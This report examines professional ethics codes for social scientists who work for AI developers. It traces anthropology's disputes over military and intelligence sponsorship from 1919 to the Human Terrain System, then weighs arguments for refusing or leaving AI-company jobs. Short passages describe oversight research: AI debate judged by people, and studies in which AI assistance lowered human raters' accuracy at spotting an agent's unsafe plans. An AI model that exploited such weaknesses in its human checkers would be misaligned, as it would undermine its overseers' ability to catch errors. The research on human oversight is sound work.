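# Professional ethics codes for social scientists who help powerful AI developers

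## Ethics codes and the work social scientists do for AI developers

A professional ethics code is a professional association's statement of how its members should act in their work. Anthropologists, psychologists, sociologists and economists all have such codes, which they wrote mostly with universities, clinics and governments in mind. In recent years, AI developers, the companies that train and sell the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also been hiring social scientists to run experiments on people, look for patterns in very large numbers of chatbot conversations and help decide how a model should behave. The best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. In this report, social scientists are people with training in anthropology, sociology, psychology, economics, political science or a related field who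 use that training in their work, whatever their job title.

A therapist who abuses a patient's trust can lose the right to practise. The consequences are much less clear for an economist who lets an employer bury a finding, or for an anthropologist who studies people without their consent. Anthropologists have argued over versions of this problem since 1919.

### What a code is and how it binds

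In *An Introduction to the Societal Roles of Ethics Codes*, Laas, Davis and Hildt define a code of ethics as an authoritative statement of the standards that apply to a group's members "just because they are members of that group". The duty therefore stays with the person from one job to the next. They list six uses for a code: setting a special standard where common sense or custom is no longer good enough, teaching newcomers, reminding experienced members of what they might forget, providing a framework for settling disputes, letting the public know what to expect, and justifying discipline or legal liability.

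Courts enforce the law for everyone in a territory, whereas a professional ethics code covers only members and usually goes further than the law. Laas and colleagues describe codes as records of how professions work out what fairness and decency require on matters the law doesn't cover. They add that in fields of rapid innovation, ethics generally comes before regulation. Once a profession has a formal code, a court can consult it when deciding what counts as reasonable care in that profession.

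A contract creates duties only between the parties who agree to it. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) requires an outside consultant to make reasonable efforts to deliver results that "are satisfactory to Anthropic". This is ordinary consultancy language and does not require flattering findings. But the people whose answers or conversations a consultant studies are not parties to the agreement, and a professional code is one of the few places where the researcher has promised them anything.

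An ethics review board, called an institutional review board in the US, is a committee that approves research on people before it starts. It reviews the risks, recruitment and consent form of each project individually. Under US federal rules, it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. Scientists, guided by their ethics code, have to decide for themselves whether to work for a particular sponsor and consider what the sponsor will do with the results. Much of the research done inside companies also never goes before a board.

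How strictly an ethics code can be enforced depends mostly on whether the profession requires a licence. In the US, clinical psychologists need a state licence to treat patients. Many states have written the American Psychological Association's ethics code into their licensing rules, so breaking the code may also break those rules, and the state board can then suspend or revoke the licence. Anthropologists and economists don't need a licence. Membership of their professional associations is voluntary, and employers can hire people who never joined or who have resigned. The American Economic Association did not adopt a code of professional conduct until 2018. The harshest penalty an association in such a field can impose is expulsion, which does some damage to a member's reputation but usually doesn't lose them their job. Most psychologists who design experiments for AI developers are in the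 same position, because research on chatbots does not require a clinical licence.

In 2007, the US Army began recruiting anthropologists for the Human Terrain System, a programme that placed social scientists with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan. Laas and colleagues recount that the executive board of the American Anthropological Association (AAA), the main US body for anthropologists, called the programme an "unacceptable application of anthropological expertise" and warned that anyone who took a job there would struggle to follow the AAA's ethics code. The board had no licences to withdraw from anthropologists who joined, and the programme ran until 2014.

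### The call of 2019 and what came of it

In February 2019, two OpenAI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which called for social scientists to help with alignment, the work of making an AI system do what people want and avoid what they do not want. Human values are too complicated to write down as precise rules, so developers ask people many questions about which outputs are better and train the model on the answers. Irving and Askell (2019) pointed out that this method can be no better than the answers. People have biases, lack expert knowledge and can only think through so much at once, and different ways of asking bring out different errors. Finding out how bad the problem is requires careful experiments on people, and Irving and Askell did not believe that a background in machine learning was enough for that.

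Irving and Askell's worked example was debate. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, a person reads the transcript and picks a winner, and the developer trains the systems to win. The hope is that when both sides argue well, the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A strong judge would reach answers they could never have found alone, while a judge swayed by prejudiced arguments would train the systems to produce more of them. They guessed that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, but did not know which side of it ordinary people are on.

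AI systems in 2019 could not hold a serious debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed testing debate with people in every role. In their prototype, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one lied about it. The judge saw only the rectangles the players drew and a single pixel that each could reveal at the end. The honest player usually won. Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a judge could demand fifteen seconds of rapid detail from each player and catch the liar stumbling, whereas an AI system might not stumble.

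Most social scientists try to understand people as they are. In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists," Irving and Askell wrote that the goal in alignment is "engineering rather than science," so researchers can train human judges who do badly and drop those who still give poor data. They thought the work might eventually take tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. A social scientist in that job studies people and also trains them to serve as one component of an AI's training process. The people who wrote ethics codes for fieldwork and clinical practice did not have that second task in mind.

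When OpenAI announced the paper *AI safety needs social scientists* in 2019, it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on AI safety full time. Its researchers had already helped organise a workshop on the subject at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a strong AI model debate little-known scientific and technical developments in front of people with no expertise in them. Across five experiments with 507 participants, judges picked the true statement out of two 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Groups of judges did better, and weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker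 AI models mostly made no comparable gain as judges, and some got worse. This is a reason to expect that developers will continue to need human judges and people who know how to study them.

The institutions have grown too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has published a research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, with a list of open problems about human judges "inspired by" the 2019 paper. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving is now cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page shows that an economics team and a team that studies how AI affects people work alongside the company's alignment researchers.

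### The jobs

Experiments on human judgement are still the closest thing to the 2019 plan. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, against 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI checker was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%, so sending those sentences to people raised the overall score to 89.3%. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but showing them only search results and evidence raised the combined score to 91.3%.

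That gain is fragile. Once raters in the DeepMind study had improved with practice, even the evidence stopped helping them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting an AI agent's unsafe plan. On the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, committees of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time with a list of Sonnet's suggested answers. Shi and colleagues present this as a comparison between conditions, not a proven causal effect. If the result holds up, a developer that gives its human checkers an AI assistant may make them more likely to miss the errors they are there to catch. Both teams recruited their raters on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay.

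Other social scientists design evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how it affects people. Psychologists are especially useful for testing effects on people, such as whether a chatbot changes its users' opinions or whether lonely users come to depend on it. Britain's AI Security Institute has a team that works on persuasion, manipulation and emotional relationships with AI. The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford has been studying how people feel while they use Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic (2026), which supplied the data, reports in early results that Claude's warmth was correlated with more positive users, and its refusals with users pushing back. Cheerful users may be drawing out the warmth, though, and none of these correlations measures dependence.

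Social scientists also analyse how people use chatbots, and the Oxford lab worked with a tool for this called Anthropic Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance a person is asking for. Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and their percentages. A Stanford group used this method on conversations from April and May 2026 and found that more than half involved people handing over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. The design protects users' privacy but makes mistakes hard to catch, because nobody can open the conversations to check how Claude sorted them. Anthropic acknowledges that a poorly worded question can produce misleading categories. The company has also used an AI interviewer to question almost 81,000 people in 159 countries, and each participant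 learns beforehand how the company plans to use the answers.

Economists are the most visible recruits. In *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, Tiku (2026) reported in July that Google had hired Alexander Imas and Anthropic had hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, all three on leave from their universities, to produce research for decision-makers in government and business. OpenAI advertised an *Economist* job for people up to five years past the doctorate who want to use "novel, large-scale datasets" to study how AI is changing the economy. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May, told Tiku that such data will not show whether a company is about to replace an outsourced worker, because that depends on how the company redesigns its work.

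Social scientists may also work on a model's character. Anthropic has a written constitution that describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. The person hired for its *Research Scientist, Societal Impacts* post would study real-world use and build evaluations of whether Claude's responses are safe and consistent with the constitution. Developers have also been hiring philosophers, as *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR. Of all these jobs, work on a model's character is the furthest from ordinary research, because whoever writes or tests a model's values helps decide how it will treat millions of people.

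### Money, data and access

Universities and governments also pay social scientists and sometimes pressure them, but AI developers combine several kinds of power that are usually separate. One is money. Tiku describes offers of better pay than a university's, possibly with stock options in a trillion-dollar company, and the appeal of these jobs also influences people who never take one. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, said that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of a future at Anthropic, and he thinks that the prospect alone can narrow what researchers study and recommend.

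The developers also hold most of the data on how people use AI, which Anthropic describes as "concentrated in a handful of labs". An economist studying how people use chatbots can read the companies' reports, use public datasets that skew towards casual use, or ask a company for access to its data.

AI companies decide who gets access to their data and models and, often, which findings are published. Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford on the companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, warns that researchers who build their methods on a company's model can see it change without notice, or lose it when the company withdraws access or raises the price. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of AI firms, told Tiku that former academics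 had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He named no firms, so nobody can check his account.

Some terms give researchers much more freedom. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, including the Oxford and Stanford labs, use Insights. It kept the right to review their work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information and information that would help people misuse the model, and it left the researchers free to publish inconvenient results. But Anthropic wrote those terms, picked the three groups and will decide how far to expand the programme.

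### Three positions

Social scientists have had to decide before whether and how to work for powerful employers, including armies, intelligence agencies and corporations, and they have taken three broad positions. Some refuse the work because they expect the employer to use whatever they produce for its own ends. Others accept it under stated conditions, such as a right to publish or to know what the work is for, and are prepared to leave if the employer breaks them. A third group holds that researchers owe the same duties to the people they study, whoever pays. They disagree about whether social scientists inside an institution change what it does, who decides whether findings are published, who can be harmed and who has to consent, and whether a profession can enforce its rules.

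## How anthropology came to write rules on government work, 1919 to 1973

The American Anthropological Association (AAA) went nearly seventy years without an ethics code before adopting one in 1971, during the Vietnam War and after two scandals over research for the US government. Its members had fought about such work once before, in 1919, when the AAA punished the man who complained about it.

### The censure of Franz Boas

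On 20 December 1919, *The Nation* published a letter from Franz Boas, who had founded academic anthropology in the US and was a past president of the American Anthropological Association (AAA). Boas wrote that he had proof that at least four anthropologists had worked as government agents during the First World War while telling foreign governments they had come to do research. He did not name them, but he accused them of having "prostituted science" by using it as a cover for spying. He thought a soldier could live by the code of morality that modern society still accepted, but a scientist's whole life was service to the truth. He also worried that every country would now distrust foreign researchers who wanted to do honest work.

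Ten days later the AAA's governing council met at Harvard and voted to censure Boas, calling his charge "unjustified" and saying it did not represent the association's opinion. According to David Price, an anthropologist who studies his discipline's dealings with the military, the council cared less about whether the charge was accurate than about whether publicity would make fieldwork harder for everyone else. The charge was accurate. Price's *Anthropologists as Spies* (The Nation, 2000) used an FBI file to show that one of the four, the Harvard archaeologist Samuel Lothrop, had spied for Naval Intelligence in the Caribbean. Lothrop spied again in the Second World War, posing as an excavator in Peru, and worried that somebody would ask "why an archaeologist spends most of his time in towns asking questions". Three of the four voted for the censure. The fourth, John Mason, did not, and later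 wrote to Boas to apologise, explaining that he had acted out of patriotic duty. AAA members did not rescind the censure until *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005).

Anthropologists may have had reasons other than approval of spying to vote against Boas in 1919. Price (2001), in *The Shameful Business*, published a 1951 letter about the vote by Leslie Spier, who had attended the meeting as a young man. Spier blamed Charles Walcott, the head of the Smithsonian Institution and a bitter enemy of Boas, for seizing on the affair, and thought that many of the others were just showing the patriotism of the day. The historian George Stocking found that most of the votes against Boas came from people with ties to Harvard or Washington, who resented the power of Boas and his students at Columbia. Still, members could have learned from the vote that accusing a colleague was risky. Hill, in *The Committee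 on Ethics*, a chapter of the AAA's 1987 ethics handbook, knew of no other member on whom the AAA had ever imposed a definite sanction.

About half of America's anthropologists contributed to the war effort in the Second World War, though few of them used fieldwork as cover. In 1948 the AAA adopted a rule on publication, urging sponsors to let researchers publish their findings without censorship as long as this did not hurt the people studied. A sponsor that disliked the results could keep its name off them but should let the researcher publish elsewhere. Yet in the early 1950s the AAA's own board made a secret agreement under which the CIA compiled a directory of members, with the regions and languages each one knew, and kept a copy.

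### Project Camelot and the statement of 1967

In 1965 Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, exposed Project Camelot, a US Army contract with American University in Washington to study the social and political conditions that could lead to civil war. The controversy broke out in Chile, and *Cold War Anthropology* (Price 2016) recounts that nobody had told the US ambassador there about the project. The Defense Department cancelled it, but the news had already spread worldwide, and many unrelated research projects in Chile had to stop.

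Many anthropologists believed, quite possibly wrongly, that the army had been paying for clandestine research and using scholars as spies. Citing later work by Horowitz, Deitchman and Wax, Hill describes evidence that the accusations were greatly exaggerated, and adds that some scholars now regard the clandestine research as a myth. Seymour Deitchman is not a neutral witness, since he had worked on counterinsurgency research at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). But Price, a severe critic of Camelot, has also called the work unclassified. The better-founded complaint is that the army wanted to understand revolts in other countries so that it could help to head them off. The AAA went on to write mostly a rule against secrecy, which would not have addressed that complaint.

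In November 1965 the AAA's fellows, the class of members who could vote, asked its board to investigate. The board gave the job to Ralph Beals of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with a foundation grant of $21,750, according to a 1966 press report, *Anthropologists' Debate*. Beals worked almost alone. He wrote to about two dozen anthropologists who knew different regions. His best informant was Elizabeth Bacon, who had served in US intelligence during the Second World War and knew CIA people in Iran and Afghanistan. Bacon explained that the agency did not need to control a foundation, because one friendly member of a grant committee could steer money towards useful projects without the others noticing. She also named six organisations as CIA fronts. Price checked her list against later disclosures and found that three were fronts, while nobody has documented the other three.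 One board member suggested printing the names of such foundations, but the published report contained none.

Beals reported that CIA agents had posed as anthropologists and that some real anthropologists had gathered intelligence under cover of fieldwork. He also reported that obscure foundations had offered money to young researchers who had failed to win grants, and that the researchers learned only afterwards that they were expected to supply information. He admitted that he could verify little of this, but he had better evidence of the suspicion it caused. Over two years, one fieldworker in Latin America was taken for a Castro supporter, a Russian communist, a Chinese communist, a CIA agent, an FBI agent, a tax spy and a Protestant missionary, though only being taken for a missionary caused him serious trouble.

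Beals did not object to government work as such. *Secret Role for Scientists Is Deplored*, a 1966 newspaper report, quotes him as calling it "perfectly acceptable" for the government to hire anthropologists to provide data on cultures, as long as everyone knew the research's sponsor and purpose. The *Statement on Problems of Anthropological Research and Ethics*, which grew out of his report, took the same position. The AAA adopted it in March 1967 by a vote of 727 to 59.

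The best-known sentence in the American Anthropological Association's 1967 Statement on Problems of Anthropological Research and Ethics is "Constraint, deception, and secrecy have no place in science." Unless Congress had declared war, universities were to take no anthropology contracts unrelated to teaching, research and public service. Academics were to keep out of clandestine intelligence work and never use anthropology as a cover for it. Researchers abroad were to reveal their sponsor and source of funds if the host country or the people they studied asked. As Price points out, the word "harm" appears nowhere in the text, and the only damage it mentions is to anthropology's reputation. The statement does repeat the 1948 proviso about protecting the people in the study, but it puts more emphasis on the discipline's reputation.

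The statement, reprinted in the American Anthropological Association's *Past AAA Statements on Ethics*, also left plenty of room for government jobs. The AAA wanted more social science advice to reach the president's office and wanted anthropologists involved when agencies planned their projects. It said that anyone taking a government job below the policy-making level should recognise that they would be committed to the agency's mission. They should also find out beforehand what their role would be and whether they could still publish and protect the privacy of the people they studied.

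The limits of a secrecy rule became clear the following year. In August 1968 the AAA's journal, *American Anthropologist*, carried a full-page US Navy advertisement for a "Research Anthropologist for Vietnam". The job was to work on psychological operations in Saigon, studying enemy propaganda and the "susceptibilities" of target audiences, for $14,409 a year plus a foreign allowance. Nothing about it was clandestine. When members protested, the editor replied that the AAA had no policy against such advertisements. A temporary ethics committee then wrote one that was also about secrecy, under which the AAA would refuse advertisements for work whose products were not available to all scholars.

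In January 1969 that committee drafted a code of ethics in a weekend and asked for a permanent committee independent of the board. Some members were furious, and one nickname for the proposed body was the "Ethical Surveillance Committee". The board refused to make the new committee independent. Members elected a permanent committee of nine, but the board asked it only to recommend what an ethics committee should do.

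### The leaked Thailand papers

The Thai government was fighting a communist insurgency with American help, and by 1966 ARPA was starting a research programme on village security in Thailand. Seven scholars who worked on the region, including the anthropologists Charles Keyes and Michael Moerman, wrote to ARPA in alarm. Keyes warned Deitchman that some colleagues saw a potential "Southeast Asian Camelot". Deitchman assured him that there would be no system of informants in every village, then asked the critics to help with the research. Keyes decided that he could do more good by talking to ARPA than by exposing it, and told the others that publicity might cause a backlash among scholars.

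The backlash came four years later, when a student antiwar group gave photocopies of private papers to Eric Wolf, the chairman of the AAA's ethics committee, and Joseph Jorgensen, one of its members, on 30 March 1970. A research assistant had taken the originals from Moerman's files at UCLA, copied them and put them back without his knowledge. Wolf and Jorgensen described the papers that November in an article for *The New York Review of Books*, "Anthropology on the Warpath in Thailand".

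None of the six documents was legally classified. One was the minutes of a 1967 summer meeting where officials and social scientists discussed how social science could help with counterinsurgency, the use of economic and political measures as well as force to defeat a rebellion. When somebody asked an official whether he wanted dialogue, he answered, "I want tools." Little came of the meeting because the government found what the scholars offered inadequate.

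A contractor, American Institutes for Research, had more success with its proposal, which ARPA funded with more than a million dollars. The contractor planned to measure which kinds of aid and pressure made villagers less open to the insurgents. If an offer of food in exchange for services was a weak incentive, the contractor wrote, "it can probably be strengthened by burning the crops". Other papers concerned the Academic Advisory Council for Thailand, a group of scholars who advised the US Agency for International Development through a contract with the University of California. An agency official had testified to the Senate that about three quarters of the agency's effort in Thailand went to counterinsurgency.

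Wolf and Jorgensen charged that anthropologists, some knowingly and some not, were supplying the knowledge that the two governments needed to keep villages loyal. Officials might use it to bring a village wells and roads, or to police or even destroy a village that sided with the rebels. Wolf and Jorgensen held that once an anthropologist hands over information, people in power can use it as they like, whatever the anthropologist intended. This argument did not depend on tracing an injury in a particular village to a particular scholar, and they did not trace one.

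The Thailand specialists answered that none of their research was secret and that they had never set out to aid the counterinsurgency. They said they had stayed close to the agencies to educate them, so that the agencies' work would help villagers rather than hurt them. Keyes's letters from 1966 support this account of motive, since he wrote them when nobody was accusing him of anything. It is less clear that the educating worked. ARPA carried on, and for a time the specialists kept receiving research money from the agencies and advisory bodies involved.

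Wolf and Jorgensen also weakened their case by casting suspicion on the Tribal Research Center in Chiang Mai, which the papers did not mention. Peter Hinton, an anthropologist who had advised the centre, replied in The New York Review of Books that the centre had turned down several approaches from ARPA and circulated its field reports freely, though he agreed that some anthropologists in Thailand did work for counterinsurgency agencies. Wolf and Jorgensen had also praised an unnamed "lone dissenter" who they said had refused to share his data. The man they meant, Delmos Jones, wrote to the Review in July 1971 that he had published his findings like everyone else and could hardly recognise himself in their description, and they apologised to him.

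### The reprimand and the Mead committee

On the day they received the papers, Wolf and Jorgensen wrote a statement saying that the papers contradicted the AAA's resolutions on secret research. The student group quoted it in a news release on 2 April. On 3 April Wolf wrote to the AAA fellows named in the papers and invited them to comment. George Foster, the AAA's president, thought the accused should have been heard before they were judged. In his letter to The New York Review of Books he also objected to the use of stolen papers, which he compared to seeking an indictment based on an illegal wiretap.

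The board, however, acted on the narrower ground that Wolf and Jorgensen had spoken as members of the ethics committee, which it had told to do nothing without its approval. Foster wrote that another committee member had attacked the Thailand work in even stronger terms but escaped rebuke because he had not identified himself as a member. In May 1970 the board reprimanded the two men and ordered the committee to stop collecting cases. It agreed that clandestine research would be unethical if it was going on, but it did not try to find out whether it was. Two board members later wrote that the board had not examined the papers carefully enough to know whether they contained significant evidence. Wolf and Jorgensen resigned. By then, Hill writes, each faction was calling the other unethical.

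In November 1970 the board appointed three anthropologists to investigate, with Margaret Mead as chair. Mead was famous well beyond anthropology, and in 1961 she had persuaded the AAA to pass a resolution in favour of disarmament. Her committee reviewed some 6,000 pages of documents. The members thought it "very likely" that US military and intelligence units had instigated secret intelligence work among Thai people, but they found no conclusive evidence. They concluded that no civilian member of the AAA had broken the 1967 statement in Thailand. They also found that some members of the ethics committee had acted unethically by making unproven charges and denying the accused due process.

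The finding in favour of the specialists was narrow, because the 1967 statement was aimed at secrecy and cover. An anthropologist who openly advised a US agency on how to keep villages loyal to the Thai government did not violate it. Mead's committee could therefore be right about the rule and still say very little about what had angered people, which was that the work served counterinsurgency at all. When the committee presented its report at the 1971 annual meeting in New York, members overwhelmingly rejected it as a whitewash, though the vote did not settle what anyone had done in Thailand. The historian Eric Wakin saw the rejection as younger anthropologists rejecting the values of their elders. A rule change may have helped them, since only fellows could vote at these meetings until early 1970.

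### The Principles of 1971

AAA members already had a code when they rejected the Mead report. After the reprimand, the remaining members of the ethics committee had returned to their assigned work and drafted the *Principles of Professional Responsibility*, which the AAA adopted in May 1971.

Clause 1 begins, "In research, anthropologists' paramount responsibility is to those they study." When interests conflict, "these individuals must come first". This was the largest change from 1967. If a sponsor's wishes endanger a village, the clause puts the village's interests first, but it doesn't specify who decides what is good for the village. The Dutch anthropologist A. J. F. Köbben had raised this problem with Wolf and Jorgensen a month earlier. "What, pray, are the interests of the people?" he asked, adding that not even progressives would agree on the answer. The clause also directs researchers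 to explain their aims to informants, consider the foreseeable effects on the wider population and tell the people likely to be affected what to expect.

Several clauses deal with secrecy. Under clause 1g, an anthropologist should not give a sponsor any report that is unavailable to the general public. Under 2a, anthropologists should not secretly share findings with some people and withhold them from others. Clause 3a forbids secret research and also "any research whose results cannot be freely derived and publicly reported". This rules out proprietary research as well as spying, because the client owns the results of proprietary research and decides whether to release them. An anthropologist who studied a company's customers for the company's private use would have broken the code, even if every customer knew who was paying.

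The rules on sponsorship also became stricter. In 1967 researchers had to name their sponsor if asked, but under clause 3b they should disclose the aims and sponsorship of all research, to avoid even the appearance of clandestine work. Under clause 5, anthropologists should consider a sponsor's purposes in light of its past behaviour before signing up, and require it to disclose where the money comes from, who is involved, what the aims are and what will happen to the results. They must keep the right to make every ethical decision in the research, and should enter into no secret agreements. Clause 6 applies the same approach to governments and rules out secret research, secret reports and debriefings.

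Clause 5 of the *Principles* comes closest to addressing the argument over Thailand, because it makes the sponsor's purpose the researcher's concern. But it does not list any purposes that anthropologists should refuse to serve. An anthropologist who carefully examined a counterinsurgency programme, approved of it and published everything could still have complied, provided they believed the work was good for the villagers.

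The rules on openness also assume that publishing protects people. Jones, who had done fieldwork among the hill people of northern Thailand, had come to doubt this. He wrote that few anthropologists would consider protecting people in a politically dangerous place by ceasing to publish descriptions of how they live. A government can learn as much from a published book as from a secret report. Hinton replied that his own unclassified work might have been just as useful to the insurgents. Wolf and Jorgensen compared that to arguing that rich and poor have the same right to sleep under the bridges of Paris. For a researcher in Jones's position, publishing would conflict with clause 1, and giving the findings only to a trusted agency would conflict with clause 3a. In such cases the preamble advises the anthropologist "not to pursue the particular piece of research".

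The epilogue describes the code as "not designed to punish", though colleagues could inquire into a member's conduct. In April 1973 the AAA added a formal grievance procedure, meant to give anyone accused in future the due process that the Thailand specialists had not received. It later softened the clauses on secrecy, and in 1995, according to its *Final Report of the Commission to Review the AAA Statements on Ethics*, it stopped judging complaints.

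## The case for refusing the work

The *Principles* of 1971 banned secret research but left anthropologists free to work openly for an army. In the summer of 2007, while the US Army was recruiting for the Human Terrain System, a group of American anthropologists calling themselves the Network of Concerned Anthropologists asked their colleagues to refuse such work. The founders included David Price, who had documented the spying that Boas complained about; Roberto González of San Jose State University; and Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork among American nuclear weapons scientists.

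Their pledge was a short statement that anthropologists could sign online. Signatories promised not to take part in research or other activities that contributed to counterinsurgency in Iraq or elsewhere in the "war on terror", and not to help the US military directly in combat, whether through torture, interrogation or tactical advice. They objected that such work, much of it covert, betrayed the trust of the people anthropologists study and helped one country occupy another.

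The Network was refusing to help a particular employer with a particular war, and its pledge stopped well short of a ban on government work. Signatories disagreed about other kinds of consulting, and some thought anthropologists could brief diplomats or work with peacekeepers without compromising themselves. Price, who had done applied research himself, told Keller (2008), in *The Ethics of a Code for Anthropologists*, that he had been able to arrange for the people he studied to see his reports.

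### The calls to leave AI companies

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped to create modern AI, published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026). He told staff at the frontier companies, the leading AI developers, that safety work there was not doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He conceded that they had real reasons to stay, since insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Like the Network, he did not ask anyone to leave their field. He runs LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build safer AI, and he told readers that it and groups like it needed "people like you". The letter is therefore partly a recruitment appeal, which is a reason for caution about his confidence in LawZero's prospects.

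Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. In a statement that Revkin (2026) reposted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI much smarter than any human. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but believed they needed to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

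David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought the company was rushing from launch to launch without enough care, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

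None of these three men argued as a social scientist, and their reasons apply equally to engineers. Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, is an economist by training. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential for manipulating users.

### The employer's purpose

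The Network's case depends mostly on a judgement about the employer's purpose. An anthropologist may record who leads a village and who is related to whom, hoping to prevent violence, but the army keeps the notes and decides how to use them. González pointed to a 2007 Pentagon presentation that called for mapping the "human terrain" across the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. He also cited a precedent from Vietnam, where the US ran a programme that officials praised as a humanitarian effort to win hearts and minds. One part of it, Phoenix, gathered files on suspected communists so that they could be arrested or killed. González put the dead at more than 26,000, including civilians. Writing in 2008, he was describing how an army could use the Human Terrain System's data, and he did not claim to know of a case where it had done so.

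For AI, the argument is that good work improves the product. A psychologist whose experiments make human judges more accurate also gives the company better training data, so its next model will probably be more capable and easier to sell. That is a reason to withhold even useful help for someone who believes, as Coxon does, that the AI race could kill everyone, but not for someone who expects AI to do much more good than harm. Refusing to help an army fight a war that the researcher condemns is easier to justify, because the harm is the mission itself, whereas AI companies say they are trying to avoid the outcome that Coxon fears.

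An employer with bad purposes may still do something that people need. *American Anthropology in Conflict*, a thesis defending the Human Terrain System, says the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan served American interests but supports the programme anyway, because its social scientists could offer commanders less violent ways to reach their objectives, such as job training for widows. The thesis argues that people who oppose a war should still try to reduce the harm it does to civilians, and that Americans were in no position to put their political opinions ahead of those civilians' lives.

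This is a serious reply, but the evidence behind it is thin. The student interviewed one member of the programme, could not visit either country and relied mostly on published articles and army documents. González cited majorities in Iraq, Afghanistan and the US who wanted American troops to leave. Both could be right, since an Iraqi who wants the soldiers gone may also want them to break down fewer doors in the meantime. Neither had asked Iraqis whether they wanted an anthropologist to advise the soldiers.

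With chatbots, the people studied more obviously want help. Lonely users who might come to depend on a chatbot are better off if a psychologist tests it for that risk before release. A psychologist can do some of this work at a university or a government institute, although the companies hold most of the data. But the risks that worry Bengio and Coxon also fall on people who never use a chatbot, and users' wishes don't determine what those people are owed.

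### Legitimacy

Researchers can also help an institution by being seen there. González thought the Human Terrain System had two purposes, collecting intelligence and winning public support for an unpopular war. The image of scholars in the field saving lives let Americans feel better about the fighting, and it could also attract young researchers who wanted to do good. If the public then objects less, the war can go on longer. This argument holds even if the anthropologist does nothing wrong and the army ignores all advice, and an honest, well-liked anthropologist would win more support for the war than a bad one.

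The same objection applies to social scientists at AI companies. Anthropic has long presented itself as the more safety-minded company, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, and respected researchers on its staff make that easier to believe. Robinson's reports are a clearer case. In a safety report, a company tells the public what it tested and why it thought a launch acceptable, and a careful author makes the report more convincing. If Robinson is right that the company was not careful enough, the quality of his reports may have hidden the problem from outsiders.

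González did not measure how much reassurance experts actually provide. Still, insiders who lend a company legitimacy can also publicly withdraw it. Huamani reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, describes a surge of public attention in the following days, though it also credits the heads of AI companies, who were calling for a slowdown. People listened to Coxon partly because he had worked at both companies. A researcher who refuses the work from the start never lends the company legitimacy, but also can't draw public attention by resigning.

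### What happens to an insider's judgement

Gusterson compared the effect of military money on research to a prevailing wind that bends a tree. He was writing about Project Minerva, a Pentagon programme that began to fund university social science in 2008. Even if nobody orders them to change a conclusion, scholars start to wonder whether criticising US foreign policy will cost them the next grant, and the field gradually adopts the military's priorities.

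Bengio describes something similar in his own career. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, and he calls this "motivated reasoning". But he spent those years mainly as a university professor, which suggests that love of the work can bias a researcher's judgement even outside a company. A researcher who leaves a company for a university or a non-profit may therefore still have the same bias.

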